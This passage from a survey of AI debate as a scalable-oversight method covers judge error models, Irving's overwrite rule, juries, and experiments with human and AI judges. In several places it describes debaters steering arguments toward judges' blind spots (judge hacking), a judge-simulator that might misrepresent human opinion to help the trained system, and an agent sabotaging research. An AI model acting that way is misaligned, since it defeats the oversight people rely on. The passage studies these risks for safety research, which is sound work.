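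The judge has to read at most three bits more than the base-2 logarithm of the number of gates in the circuit, which is 23 bits for a million gates. Twenty of those bits identify the gate Bob means, one gives its output and two give its inputs. The full transcript is much longer, because Alice still has to write down the output of all million gates.

When the answer depends on every bit of a million-bit input, the judge needs to read about 20 bits. He decides after each bit where to look next, and each bit gives him two ways to go on, so 20 bits let him reach only about a million different places. Choosing at random where to look would barely reduce the number of bits he needs.

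Even if the judge answers only a few queries, they can be hard. A logic gate is easy to check because its rule is simple and well known. But in the debate about statistical assumptions, the last claim may be that a certain paper is correct and supports the assumption. An expert might need days to check that claim, yet the theory counts it as one query and assumes the judge can answer it.

Debaters could break down the claim about the paper further until the judge can answer easily, but each extra round makes it less likely that a random path reaches the mistake. With a sensitivity of 4, a fourth round quadruples the number of debates needed. Some claims may also not break down into steps that this judge understands, which was the critic's worry about the boss and the perpetual motion machine.

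The result about the judge's reading time also assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power, so Bob can always find the gate that is wrong and point to it. If he can't find it, as in an obfuscated argument, the judge doesn't know which 23 bits to read. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether such short checks are still possible when the debaters have limited computing power.

### Questioning a single AI system

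Most people who use AI today have no second system arguing against the first. In *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) ask when a person can verify one system's answer just by questioning that system. In their example, an AI system produces a schedule for a conference organiser and says that the schedule has no conflicts. The organiser couldn't easily have made the schedule, but can compare two entries and see that a speaker called Lee is booked in two places at 10:15.

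An answer counts as evidence only if the question has a known chance of exposing a false claim, whatever the AI system replies. The organiser can ensure this by writing a complete list of requirements beforehand and drawing one at random each time. If there are 100 requirements and the schedule violates one, a correctly performed check has a 1 in 100 chance of finding the violation. Asking the system to explain itself may help the organiser decide where to look, but the explanation isn't evidence, because a false one can sound as good as a true one.

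People also make mistakes when they check. Let *q* be the highest probability that a false claim passes a check performed correctly, and let *c* be the lowest probability that the person performs it correctly. A false claim then passes with probability at most

1 − c(1 − q)

The organiser multiplies these numbers together, one for each passed check, and accepts the schedule when the product falls to the error rate they will tolerate. If any check fails, the organiser rejects the schedule. Zhang and colleagues prove that the organiser accepts a false claim no more often than this rate, even if the AI system adapts its answers to the questions.

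With *q* = 0.99 and *c* = 0.9, each passed check contributes a factor of 0.991, so reaching a 5% error rate takes 332 checks. It would be quicker to go through all 100 requirements once. More checks also give a correct schedule more chances to fail by mistake. If the organiser performs 99.9% of checks correctly, 299 checks are needed, and a correct schedule is guaranteed only about a 74% chance of acceptance, even if the AI system always supplies the right records. In a debate, an opponent who had noticed the problem with Lee could point it out, and the organiser would only have to compare two entries.

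Several small checks can be more reliable than one big one. Zhang and colleagues compare two ways to check the product of two matrices, or tables of numbers. A reviewer who multiplies the matrices again has an exact test but may make a mistake, and in their example accepts a wrong product up to 6.2% of the time. The reviewer can instead do five quick randomised tests, each of which exposes a wrong product at least half the time if done correctly. Together, these tests accept a wrong product at most 3.3% of the time and a correct one at least 91% of the time. However, these rates depend on assumed figures for how demanding each task is. If the full multiplication is half as demanding as assumed, its rate of accepting wrong products also falls below the 5% Zhang and colleagues were aiming for.

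Zhang and colleagues have not tested any of this on people. They report simulations in which a weaker AI model questioned a stronger one without following the prescribed checks. When Haiku 4.5 questioned Sonnet 4.6, both older Anthropic models, on a set of difficult science questions, Haiku accepted 67% of Sonnet's correct first answers and 15% of its wrong ones. When the researchers told Sonnet to defend a wrong answer to these questions, it succeeded in 6% of cases, or 9% if they also told it that it faced a smaller model. On the harder questions of Humanity's Last Exam, Haiku accepted 25% of the correct first answers and 32% of the wrong ones. Zhang and colleagues suggest that Haiku may have lacked the knowledge to check the hard claims and challenged only those it partly understood.

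## How many wrong verdicts a protocol can bear

Most of these protocols leave the judge one small question and assume the judge answers it correctly. But people sometimes get small questions wrong, and the harm this does depends on whether they would make the same mistake if asked again.

Suppose the last question is whether a study has a serious flaw. Each person who reads the study has a 70% chance of answering correctly, and the mistakes come from haste or misreading. If several people answer separately and the majority decides, most of the mistakes cancel out. Now suppose the debater who is wrong speaks longer, and this sways people enough that each has only a 40% chance of answering correctly. Asking more people then makes a wrong verdict more likely.

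| Number of people | Chance of a correct majority, if each is right 70% of the time | Chance of a correct majority, if each is right 40% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 40% |
| 5 | 84% | 32% |
| 25 | 98% | 15% |
| 101 | over 99.9% | 2% |

A judge's misreadings are random errors, while its preference for long speeches is a systematic error. Training averages over many verdicts, so UK AISI expects random errors to "wash out over the course of training" and worries only about systematic ones.

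### When the judge's answers vary

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) models human judgment as a noisy oracle. An oracle is a source of answers whose inner workings are hidden. A noisy oracle says yes with a fixed probability for each question, and each answer is independent of the others. If 75% of raters would say that a study has a clear flaw, the oracle says so with probability 0.75.

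The method is "doubly efficient" because it limits the work of both the judge and the honest debater. In the 2018 theory, an honest debater may need an impossibly long computation, but with this method it needs little more effort than doing the task step by step, and it can still beat an opponent with unlimited computing power. The method requires a task that people could check themselves if they had time to read a complete record of the steps.

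Suppose a researcher wants to know whether caffeine helps college students learn. Her plan is to collect the studies, drop any with clear methodological flaws, keep only randomised trials that measured final exam results after at least six weeks, and combine what is left statistically. The debate goes like this:

1. Alice carries out the plan one step at a time. Wherever it requires a human judgment, she states the probability that a person would say yes, for example 75% that a certain study has a clear flaw.
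2. A random draw with that probability settles the step. Alice and Bob each supply part of the random number, so neither can fix the result.
3. If Bob thinks that one of the probabilities is wrong, he stops the debate there, and many raters answer that single question. Alice wins if the share who say yes is close enough to her number, and otherwise Bob wins.
4. If Bob never stops the debate, Alice's final answer stands.

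The raters can check Alice's number only approximately, so she can misstate every probability a little without losing. In a plan with thousands of steps, these small errors could add up and reverse the conclusion. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore assume the plan is not too sensitive to such errors. Suppose two groups of raters never differ by more than δ in their probability of saying yes to any question. The plan is K-Lipschitz if its chance of ending in yes differs by less than K × δ between the two groups.

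For example, if the conclusion requires a yes to all of 100 questions, each nearly certain to get one, lowering each probability by 0.1 percentage points lowers the chance of reaching the conclusion by almost ten points, so K is about 100. If the plan picks one of the 100 questions at random and uses its answer as the conclusion, K is about 1. A low K is much like the stability that prover-estimator debate requires of an argument.

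The number of answers needed from raters then grows in proportion to K², however many steps the plan has. It grows with the square because measuring a share ten times as precisely takes a hundred times as many answers. Even when K is 1, the published protocol needs about 20 million answers to measure the share to within a sixth of a percentage point. An opinion poll with that margin of error would need about 350,000. The constants in the proof are clearly loose, and a computer-checked version uses different ones, so the theorem is a better guide to how the number of answers grows than to how many a real debate would need.

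If carrying out the whole plan with real raters would give the right answer at least two times out of three, the debater on the right side wins at least 60% of these debates. Repeating the debate 101 times and taking the majority verdict raises this to about 98%.

But the raters define the right answer here. If 75% of them would call a sound study flawed because they misunderstand its statistics, Alice is correct to say 75%, and Bob loses if he objects. The protocol reliably produces the result that carrying out the plan with these raters would give, even when that result rests on their shared mistakes. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether debate can still work when the judge gives wrong answers to some limited set of questions.

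### Letting the opponent overrule the judge

One of them returned to this problem two years later. Irving (2025), in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, assumes that the judge does not make too many mistakes, but that nobody knows where they are. In symbols, for a question x drawn from a distribution μ,

P(the judge is wrong about x) ≤ ε

The distribution μ describes how often each question comes up, and ε is the maximum share of them that the judge gets wrong. Irving hopes designers can find other ways to handle the kinds of questions they know people get wrong.

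He then lets Bob, who is trying to refute Alice's claim, overrule the judge. Bob chooses a set of questions that makes up no more than a fraction ε of μ. Whenever the debate reaches one of them, Bob can replace the judge's answer with any other.

In the debate about a statistical assumption, Alice has to show that a majority of 90 papers are correct and support it. If μ is uniform over the 90 questions about these papers and ε is 10%, Bob can overwrite nine answers. Alice still wins if the judge would accept 60 of the papers, since she keeps 51, but she loses if the judge would accept only 50, since that leaves her with 41.

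Irving's rule protects against the judge's mistakes because, if the assumption holds, Bob's allowance of overwrites covers all of them. When Alice's claim is false and only the judge's mistakes support it, Bob can correct those answers. However, he can also replace right answers with wrong ones, so a true claim wins only if its argument would survive any set of errors within his allowance. If both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can win exactly when she has such an argument. Like the limit on sensitivity in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, Irving's rule therefore makes true claims lose when their arguments are fragile.

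In practice, Bob can't write down his set, because it would have to cover every question that might come up. If he decided as he went along, he would overwrite whichever answers hurt him, and nobody could tell whether he was exceeding his allowance. Irving's solution borrows from OpenAI's rules for cross-examination. Once the debaters have the main question, the designers save a copy of Bob and call the copy Cliff. They can then show Cliff any single question and ask whether to reject the judge's answer to it.

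The designers reset Cliff after each question, so he can't adapt to how the debate is going, and his answer to each question is fixed. To check how often he rejects questions, they sample from μ. If ε is 1%, Cliff should reject no more than about 100 out of 10,000. Alice and Bob start from the same saved state as Cliff, so they can anticipate what he will reject.

The difficulty is that Cliff must have thought everything through in advance. Irving would like to build up his list gradually as the debate proceeds, but different branches of an argument can lead to the same question, so the designers can't simply give each branch a share of the allowance. He is also unsure how much of the guarantee is left when the debaters have limited computing power, though he suspects some of it would survive.

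### Which questions reach the judge

A more serious problem is how to choose μ. It could describe the questions people normally answer, or the questions that reach the judge once the debaters have learned to play well. Irving points out that these may be extremely different, because the debaters influence what the judge has to decide.

Suppose people are wrong about only 1% of everyday questions, and nearly all of those questions involve conditional probability. If debaters discover this, a debater with a weak case will steer every argument towards conditional probability. A judge who is right about 99% of everyday questions may then be wrong in most debates. This would be a form of the judge hacking that Kenton and colleagues expect by default.

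If μ describes everyday questions, Bob can still correct all of these mistakes, because questions that hardly ever come up in everyday life use up hardly any of his allowance. Suppose the 90 questions about the papers are among a million equally likely ones. Even if ε is only 0.01%, Bob can overwrite 100 answers, which is enough for all 90, so Alice can't use a single paper.

If μ instead describes the questions in actual debates, Bob's allowance is a real limit. Designers can also learn what these questions are by watching the trained debaters, whereas the everyday distribution may be unknown. But the debaters may have picked the questions for their difficulty, so there is little reason to expect the judge to be wrong only rarely. Irving stresses that the bound on the judge's errors is an assumption in both cases.

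Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI safety, gave a more extreme example in reply to Irving. He replaced the judge with a "halting oracle", which can tell whether any computer program will eventually stop, something no ordinary program can do in general. Alice claims that a particular program stops, and μ is spread evenly over all programs. Bob can overwrite every answer relevant to this program, because those answers are a tiny fraction of the total. Even though this judge never makes a mistake, Alice loses unless she can prove her claim without the oracle.

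Dai assumed that Bob chooses his set after seeing the question, as in Irving's protocol. If Bob had to choose beforehand, he couldn't target one program. But he might then fill his set with questions that decide many debates and leave out the questions the judge actually gets wrong.

Dai also objected that nobody can measure ε. Irving had said he wanted assumptions about people that experiments could verify. But an experiment to measure ε needs the right answers, which are often unavailable, as with scoring rules.

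Irving suggests two ways to set ε. Designers can sometimes get more accurate answers by spending more, for example on a team of experts who take longer. If they also know μ, which he admits is hard to know, the difference between the experts' answers and an ordinary judge's gives them some idea of ε. Otherwise, they can raise ε until debate begins to fail at the work they need it to do, such as AI safety research, and then lower it a little. Irving concedes that this option "isn't amazing", but he expects designers to set many safety parameters this way.

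Comparing the judge with experts would not reveal mistakes that the experts share. The other method protects against as many wrong verdicts as it can while keeping debate useful, which may not be enough. If debate stops being useful when ε reaches 2% but the judge is wrong 5% of the time, the designers will choose a value below 2% and have no sign that it is too low. Irving didn't respond to the halting example.

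Another reader, Roger Dearnaley, thought that a single error rate was too simple. Error rates vary with the person and the task, and people make more mistakes when they are ill, tired, rushed or manipulated. Manipulation seems the most important of these for debate, because it causes mistakes in the direction the debater wants.

### What the safety case asks of people

UK AISI's safety case sketch faces the same problem. It considers an AI agent that does AI research inside a company and might work in a sealed data centre for 12 hours before sending out something like a research paper. The sketch requires human verdicts to reward correct answers reliably enough across the questions that judges have to decide. Most of these verdicts come from an AI system that simulates human judges, so there must not be too much systematic error in either people's beliefs about the world or the simulation's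 predictions of how people would judge.

For the first part, the developers could run trial debates. In mathematics they could compare the verdicts with known answers, though people who judge mathematics well may judge other subjects badly. In other fields they could at least look for well-known biases, but they would miss any that nobody has discovered. They would also have to decide how much systematic error is acceptable. For the second part, the main danger is a simulator that deliberately misrepresents human opinion, perhaps to help the system being trained. Since the simulator doesn't need superhuman abilities, UK AISI hopes tests could show that it is incapable of this.

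The sketch allows for some wrong verdicts. It assumes that sabotaging the research would take a certain number of bad actions, and that the agent's error rate is too low to produce that many in one run. Suppose sabotage takes 50 bad actions. If the agent takes 1,000 actions and the training fails to prevent bad ones in 1% of cases, the expected number of bad actions is ten, which is too few. But this reasoning is risky when errors are systematic. If the 1% consists almost entirely of one kind of statistical analysis, a project that needs a lot of such analysis could contain far more than 50 bad actions.

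The developers would also hold several more debates about the finished paper and use it only if it passes all of them. This protects well against a judge who sometimes overlooks a flaw, but not against one who always overlooks it.

UK AISI limits the agent to technical and conceptual questions about AI research and excludes value judgments, partly because it expects people to have less systematic bias on the remaining questions. It still expects reasoning failures and cognitive biases, and thinks good human input will be one of the hardest parts of the case to establish. One of its suggestions is to let debaters block kinds of claims people are likely to get wrong, which is close to Irving's rule.

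Wei Dai doubts that people can meet this requirement when a question is unlike anything they have considered before. He thinks people deal with such questions by doing philosophy, which is very slow, and that they tend to accept wrong philosophical ideas and are then hard to talk out of them. A debater could therefore confuse a judge just by raising unfamiliar questions, during training as well as afterwards. Excluding value judgments removes some of these questions, but AI research raises others, such as what counts as good evidence.

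Irving replied that it may be enough to recognise where our theories stop being reliable. Newtonian physics is wrong, but physicists know the energies and distances at which they have tested it. Likewise, a debater could argue that a question lies beyond what people can judge, and the protocol would then give no answer. People would lose some of what the AI systems had worked out. Irving thinks this is probably tolerable unless people are in a competition that only perfect answers can win. Dai objected that nobody can state the limits of a philosophical theory so precisely. The judge also still has to decide whether a question is too unfamiliar to judge. That may be easier than answering it, but a persuasive debater could presumably mislead the judge about this too.

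### Several judges instead of one

Another approach is to reduce systematic errors by using several judges who make different ones. Voudouris calls this "debate-by-jury" in *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?* (2026), and sees the main danger as debaters who steer arguments towards the judge's blind spots. Voudouris, Witte and Akata argue in *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* (2026), as summarised by Carro and colleagues, that systematic errors can let dishonest debaters win and that diverse juries may reduce this risk. Recursive debates, in which debaters repeatedly split a claim, seem especially exposed, because a dishonest debater can try to split a false claim so that the falsehood ends up in a question the judge gets wrong.

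The mathematical case for juries goes back to Condorcet's theorem of 1785. If jurors judge independently and each is more likely to be right than wrong, the majority becomes more reliable as the jury grows, and approaches certainty. The table at the start of this section shows this for jurors who are right 70% of the time. It also shows that the majority becomes less reliable as the jury grows if jurors are right 40% of the time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* notes that such results also assume a correct answer exists, which some people would deny for the value judgments that UK AISI excludes.

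Diversity matters because it can make one juror's systematic error behave like random error across the jury. Suppose each juror has a blind spot covering 10% of questions and always gets those wrong. Asking the same juror again never helps. But if three jurors have independent blind spots, the majority is wrong on only 2.8% of questions, and with seven jurors this falls to about 0.3%. If all the jurors have the same blind spot, the majority is wrong on 10% of questions however many jurors there are.

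Real juries are somewhere in between. *SLMJury* (2026), which studies panels of AI judges, gives a formula for this. If each of *n* jurors is wrong with probability *e*, and the correlation between any two jurors' mistakes is ρ, the variance of the share of jurors who are wrong is

e(1 − e) × [1 + (n − 1)ρ] / n

A jury's vote corrects fewer mistakes when jurors tend to make them on the same questions. For a given jury size and error rate, this tendency raises the variance of the fraction of jurors who are wrong. For a single juror who is wrong 10% of the time, the variance is 0.09. With seven such jurors, it falls to about 0.013 if their mistakes are independent, but only to about 0.051 if the correlation between any two jurors' mistakes is 0.5. At that correlation, adding more jurors can't bring it below 0.045.

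How much a jury helps therefore depends on why people make mistakes. UK AISI's *Cognitive Science*, part of its research agenda, lists idiosyncratic priors, limited attention, cognitive biases, flawed reasoning and moral blind spots among the causes of systematic error. Idiosyncratic priors differ from person to person, so a jury should help with those. Many cognitive biases are common to nearly everyone, and people from the same culture may share their moral blind spots. Voudouris warns that a jury can amplify a shared bias, as happens in the table when length sways most of the jurors.

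A jury can also protect against a few members whom a debater has bribed or manipulated, if the designers combine the scores carefully. When four judges score an answer 6, 7, 7 and 8 and a fifth gives it 1,000, the average rises above 200, but the middle score is still 7. *RoPoLL* proves that a single corrupted AI judge can distort an average without limit, and proposes a method that tolerates corruption in up to half of the jury.

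Voudouris, Witte and Akata leave open how to weigh jurors' confidence, how diverse jurors need to be, whether they should talk to each other, and whether to mix people with AI systems. Carro and colleagues have since tested several of these choices. But their tests used fixed claims, and Voudouris and colleagues consider it crucial how well a jury judges the worst claims that debaters can reach. Being right about 97.2% of questions doesn't protect three jurors from a debater that can reliably steer the debate to the other 2.8%.

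For this reason, a jury might work better with Irving's rule than alone. If the jury is wrong on 2.8% of the questions about the 90 papers, compared with 10% for a single judge, the designers can let Bob overwrite two answers instead of nine. Alice then needs the jury to accept 48 of the papers to win, instead of 55.

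## Experiments with human judges and their prior beliefs

The benefit of a jury or an allowance for errors depends on how often people misjudge debates, which only experiments can show. Irving and Askell (2019), in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, proposed starting experiments at once with people in every role, because AI systems could not yet debate well in ordinary language. They expected debate to amplify the judge's existing tendencies. A biased judge might end up giving unbiased verdicts if they adjust when someone points out the bias, but could become more biased if they welcome anything that supports their existing view.

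Irving and Askell's own trials were informal. In one, two debaters argued over whether a picture showed a cat or a dog, and the judge saw only a pixel or two of it. The honest debater usually won, but Irving and Askell were wary of this result because a judge could expose a human liar by giving each side 15 seconds to name as many details as possible, a test that a lying AI system might pass easily. In another trial, about theoretical computer science, a lay judge misunderstood the question and sided with the liar. The honest expert could have cleared this up but didn't know what the judge was thinking, so Irving and Askell let a judge ask questions in the next debate.

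Irving and Askell hoped to find or train "superjudges", people who are unusually good at judging debates. They were following the example of Philip Tetlock's Good Judgment Project, which found that some amateurs predicted world events better than many professionals and kept doing so for years. The project also found that brief training in probability improved ordinary forecasters' predictions for a year or more. Irving and Askell wanted to know whether people who judge debates well on one subject also judge them well on others.

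### Judges with no strong opinion

OpenAI's physics debates began the same year. Several later experiments used questions about short stories, where it is easy to give the debaters an advantage over the judge by letting only them read the full story.

In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues gave judges 90 seconds with a story of about 5,000 words. Writers who had read the whole story supplied one argument for the right answer and one for a wrong answer, with a few quotations. The quotations helped the judges, but the arguments didn't, possibly because the writers hadn't replied to each other. A follow-up, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), therefore added rebuttals and gave judges up to five minutes. Judges chose the right answer 72% of the time with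 the arguments and rebuttals, and 75% of the time with only the story and the quotations. The difference was small enough to be chance.

Michael and colleagues did not let the judge read the story. The debaters, most of them from New York University's debate team, could read all of it and quote short passages, which on average revealed only 3.5% of the text. Judges chose the right answer in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies.

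The judges competed for places on a leaderboard. Their score was

log₂(p) − 0.05t

where *p* is the final probability they gave to the right answer and *t* is the number of times they asked for another round. This is the logarithmic scoring rule with a small charge for time. A judge who says 50% and stops immediately scores −1. The average was −0.89 in debates and −1.24 in consultancies, so judges would have scored better by saying 50% than by listening to the consultant.

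Judges were also better calibrated after debates. Their stated confidence differed from their accuracy by 11 percentage points on average, compared with 17 after consultancies. But judges who were at least 95% confident after a debate were right only 88% of the time.

Some of the judges' mistakes look easy to prevent. In a third of the debates with a wrong verdict, the judge had stopped after one round or immediately after changing their mind, which left the debaters no chance to respond. In nearly half, the honest debater had overlooked useful evidence. The two best judges made no mistakes in 36 debates between them. This is encouraging for the idea of superjudges, though luck may explain part of their record, since there were only 19 participants.

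Michael and colleagues asked judges only to work out which answer the question's author had marked as correct, and didn't tell them to punish lies. Judges still usually ruled against a debater they caught in an obvious lie, so honest judging came close to the falsehood rule in practice, at least with debaters this skilled.

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) repeated this kind of experiment with AI debaters that could read the story. According to a review, *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024), 88% of human judges were right after a debate, compared with 60% of those who answered without one. Letting judges speak between rounds made little difference. A few months earlier, Michael and colleagues had found no benefit from debate when GPT-4 argued, partly because it lied badly as a consultant and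 chose poor quotations as a debater.

Since the judges had no prior opinion about the stories, these experiments showed little about false priors. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes the ideal judge as having a neutral prior and not knowing which side the untrusted model favours. Other judges may show confirmation bias, giving too much weight to evidence for what they already believe, or automation bias, assuming that a machine's answer is right. Two studies have since measured judges' prior beliefs and whether debate corrected them.

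### Claims about COVID-19

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) used 121 claims about COVID-19 that experts had checked against journal articles. One was that homemade cloth masks block fewer bacteria and viruses than surgical masks. The judges, chosen from a survey of 650 people in the United States, were 34 people with mainstream views and 34 sceptics, who thought that the virus was man-made and that vaccines and masks didn't work.

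Each judge first said whether a claim was true and how confident they were. Two copies of GPT-4o then debated the claim over three rounds, one arguing that it was true and the other that it was false, and the judge could question them. The debaters could cite web pages that the judge could not open, some reliable and some misleading. The experiment included 448 debates and 448 consultancies.

| Judges | Right before debate | Right after debate | Right before consultancy | Right after consultancy |
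|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64.2% | 71.1% | 63.4% | 55.9% |
| Sceptical | 62.0% | 69.0% | 59.3% | 64.3% |
| All | 63.2% | 70.1% | 61.4% | 60.0% |

Debate improved both groups' accuracy by about seven points. Rahman and colleagues emphasise debate's advantage over consultancy, which was 15.2 points for mainstream judges and 4.7 for sceptics. The advantage was larger for mainstream judges mostly because consultancy misled them so badly, so the difference isn't evidence that debate helps sceptics less. The sceptics' 4.7 points could also be due to chance.

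Consultants often changed judges' minds, both toward the right answer and away from it. Judges who were wrong switched 75% of the time when the consultant argued for the right answer, and judges who were right switched 51% of the time when the consultant argued for the wrong one. Mainstream judges abandoned a right answer less often when the consultant's role was replaced by two opposing debaters, in 9% of debates compared with 23% of consultancies.

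The judges' Brier penalties follow the same pattern. Debate lowered the average penalty from 0.27 to 0.23, while consultancy raised it from 0.27 to 0.34. After consultancy, judges did worse on average than if they had always answered 50%, which gives a penalty of 0.25.

However, this was a weaker test of false priors than it sounds. The sceptics were almost as accurate as the mainstream judges before hearing any arguments, so their general views hardly made them more likely to be wrong about these particular claims. For example, someone who trusts masks may reject the true claim about cloth masks.

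Among judges who began with a wrong answer, debate corrected 62% of those whose initial confidence was at most 40%, but only 33% of those whose initial confidence was 70% or more. Judges who reason by Bayes' rule would also need more evidence to give up a strongly held belief, so this isn't necessarily bias. But a short debate still leaves most confident mistakes uncorrected.

The comparison with consultancy is also flawed. Rahman and colleagues ran the consultancies first, then chose 51 of the 68 judges for the debates, favouring those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. The debate judges were probably better than average and had more practice. Those advantages don't explain why these judges became more accurate during a debate, but less careful judges might have gained less.

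### False beliefs about little-known technologies

Carro and colleagues wrote their questions so that a false general belief would tend to produce a false answer about a detail. They chose ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about, such as controlled nuclear fusion, mirror-image molecules and pictures of black holes. Participants first said, for example, whether anyone had built aircraft that could reliably fly faster than sound. They then chose between two statements about the 1970s: that the United States had banned supersonic passenger flights, or that it had funded research and concluded that such flights weren't viable. Someone who thinks supersonic aircraft don't exist will find the second more plausible, although the first is true.

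The debaters were two copies of Anthropic's AI model Claude Opus 4.5. They had no documents that the judge lacked, so their advantage was the model's general ability and what it had learned in training. Each made three statements of up to 100 words, without knowing what the judge believed. Across five experiments, 507 people each judged only one debate or consultancy, so nobody could learn from earlier ones.

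| Judge's general belief | Right before debate | Right after debate | Right before consultancy | Right after consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 61.7% | 70.2% | 60.4% | 58.3% |
| False | 20.0% | 44.4% | 37.5% | 34.4% |
| All | 41.3% | 57.6% | 51.3% | 48.8% |

Of the 92 people who answered a question again after reading a debate, 19 changed from wrong to right and 4 from right to wrong. Of the 80 who questioned a consultant instead, 16 changed to the right answer and 18 to the wrong one. Yet confidence rose more among those who questioned a consultant, from 57 to 73 out of 100, than among those who read a debate, from 58 to 68.

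So people can correct a false prior by reading two AI systems argue, at least when they don't hold it strongly. This is the best evidence so far that human judges can meet the requirement about priors, but it is modest. The final accuracy of 57.6% is 53 right answers out of 92, and random guessing would do at least that well about one time in eleven. The debate group also happened to start ten points below the consultancy group, which gave it more room to improve, and it finished only about nine points above.

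It is also far from the 90% that OpenAI wanted in its physics debates. Judges who started with a false general belief still chose the wrong answer 56% of the time. If most judges shared such a belief, they would reward debaters more often for defending it than for correcting it. But only 45 judges were in this group, so the true figure could easily be below half. Neither group's improvement was statistically significant by itself after Carro and colleagues corrected for the number of tests they ran.

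Another 89 people took part in a test of whether a debate changes more than one answer. They read a debate about one detail of a technology and then answered a question about a different detail. After the debate on American policy, for instance, the new question might be whether an accident in 2000 involved a commercial supersonic flight or a test flight. These judges were right 58.4% of the time, compared with 50.6% on the question they had answered before the debate. We would expect this difference if the debate had corrected their general belief, but chance could easily explain it.

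Judges had some sense of when they were right. In the larger group that Carro and colleagues pooled for this analysis, 61% of all verdicts were correct, compared with 74% of those with a stated confidence of at least 75. Raising the cutoff to 85 kept just over a quarter of the verdicts, and only 75% of these were correct. Designers could discard the less confident verdicts, but a quarter of the rest would still be wrong.

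All these figures come from debaters who were told to win but were not trained against human judges. A trained debater might discover that people with a certain misconception nearly always accept a certain kind of argument. Training would also improve the debater with the right answer, so accuracy could rise or fall. In *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a talk on the story experiments, Julian Michael is encouraged that stronger debaters made verdicts more accurate. But he notes that his own human trials covered only one kind of task, and that researchers have mostly shown that debate makes supervisors more accurate, whereas the aim is to train more truthful models. He and his colleagues had also warned that their student debaters might have missed a winning dishonest strategy.

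### Voting and discussion among judges

Carro and colleagues also tested whether several people judge better than one. After the experiments, they sorted 216 participants into groups of three who had read the same debate, and counted each group's votes. The majority was right 43.1% of the time before the debate and 62.5% after it. Giving more weight to confident judges raised these figures to 45.8% and 65.3%, and the second was the highest final accuracy in the human experiments.

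This is about as much as jury theory predicts. Three independent judges who are each right 60% of the time have a 65% chance of a correct majority. The results also confirm that shared mistakes make group judgments less reliable, as the theory predicts. With weighted votes, groups were right 86% of the time when most members started with a true general belief, but only 44% of the time when most started with a false one.

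In another experiment, group discussion did not make judges more accurate. 127 people read a debate and then discussed it in small online groups for three to ten minutes. Reading the debate raised their accuracy from 52% to 63%. After the discussion, accuracy was 62%, but confidence had risen from 66 to 71. When a person discussed the debate with two AI models instead, accuracy went from 54% to 57%, which may be chance. If designers want several human judges, these results favour collecting their verdicts separately.

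### AI judges with assigned beliefs

Prior beliefs are harder to study in AI judges, because the models already know the answers to many of the questions. When Carro and colleagues asked the models without assigning any beliefs, most were right at least 84% of the time before the debate. Debate then had mixed effects. GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90%. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, though this drop could be due to chance. Gemma, a much smaller model with public weights, fell from 72% to 48%. Gemma was right 68% of the time when the true side's argument came first and 27% when it came second.

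Carro and colleagues created false priors by writing a general belief into the models' instructions. Sonnet judges with a false belief were right 13% of the time before the debate and 8% after it, and GPT-5.2's accuracy fell from 17% to 6%. Gemini 2.5 Pro improved, but only from 4% to 20%. Judges with a true belief became more accurate with all three models.

It is doubtful whether these were beliefs. The instructions told the judge to answer from an assigned point of view, but to revise it if the debate gave strong enough reasons. A model that kept to the false view may just have been doing what it thought the researchers wanted. The human results are more relevant to whether debate can change someone's mind.

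Rahman and colleagues described each human participant to GPT-4o, including age, education, politics and opinions about COVID-19, and asked it to judge as that person. After debates, these AI judges were right 77.3% of the time, or 78.5% if the debaters could read the description too. GPT-4o without a description was right 69.8% of the time, about the same as the human judges' 70.1%. Letting the debaters tailor their arguments to the judge did not visibly reduce the judges' accuracy, though nobody had trained the debaters to exploit the descriptions.

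These judges were accurate but didn't imitate people very well. They gave the same verdict as the person they were imitating in 66% of debates, slightly less often than GPT-4o did without a description. Two judges with these accuracies would agree about 61% of the time even if their mistakes were unrelated. Describing a person to a model therefore seems a poor way to build the stand-in for human judges that the original proposal requires, even if it produces better verdicts.

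Carro and colleagues also had AI judges discuss a debate in panels. Some panels consisted entirely of copies of Sonnet, some assigned a true belief and the others a false one. In panels of three, a lone judge with the true belief gave way 26% of the time, while a lone judge with the false belief gave way 18% of the time. In panels of seven, judges in the minority gave way 17% of the time when they were right and 9% when they were wrong. Debate relies on the truth being easier to defend, but these judges gave up true beliefs more often than false ones, though the difference in the smaller panels could be chance. Requiring a panel of three copies to agree lowered its accuracy from 49% to 44%.

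Panels of different models did better. Their minority judges switched to the majority's answer more often when they were wrong than when they were right (28% versus 11% in panels of seven), and discussion raised the accuracy of the seven-judge panels from 58% to 64%. But Carro and colleagues also gave each judge in the mixed panels a different demographic description, so it is unclear whether the variety of models or of descriptions caused the improvement.

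## Experiments with AI judges

Training by debate needs far more verdicts than people can give. In *Research update: RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy uplift alongside judge hacking*, Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026) used 512 debates in each training step, so a run of 100 steps used about 51,000. A person who spent ten minutes on each would need roughly 8,500 hours. Wells and colleagues estimated that a run cost about $250.

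Some of the work is also too long for people to read. Kenton and colleagues point out that an AI agent's attempt at a single task can run to millions of tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write. Automatic tests are fast enough, but they can't show whether code is easy to maintain or whether a research idea is any good. Kenton and colleagues therefore expect developers to use each generation of AI systems to judge the next one during training. People would write the debate rules, audit the results and revise the rules.

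An AI judge applies the same instructions from the first debate to the last, and designers can average several of its verdicts on a debate to remove much of its random error. Its systematic errors remain and can affect all 51,000 debates, whereas human judges differ in at least some of their mistakes.

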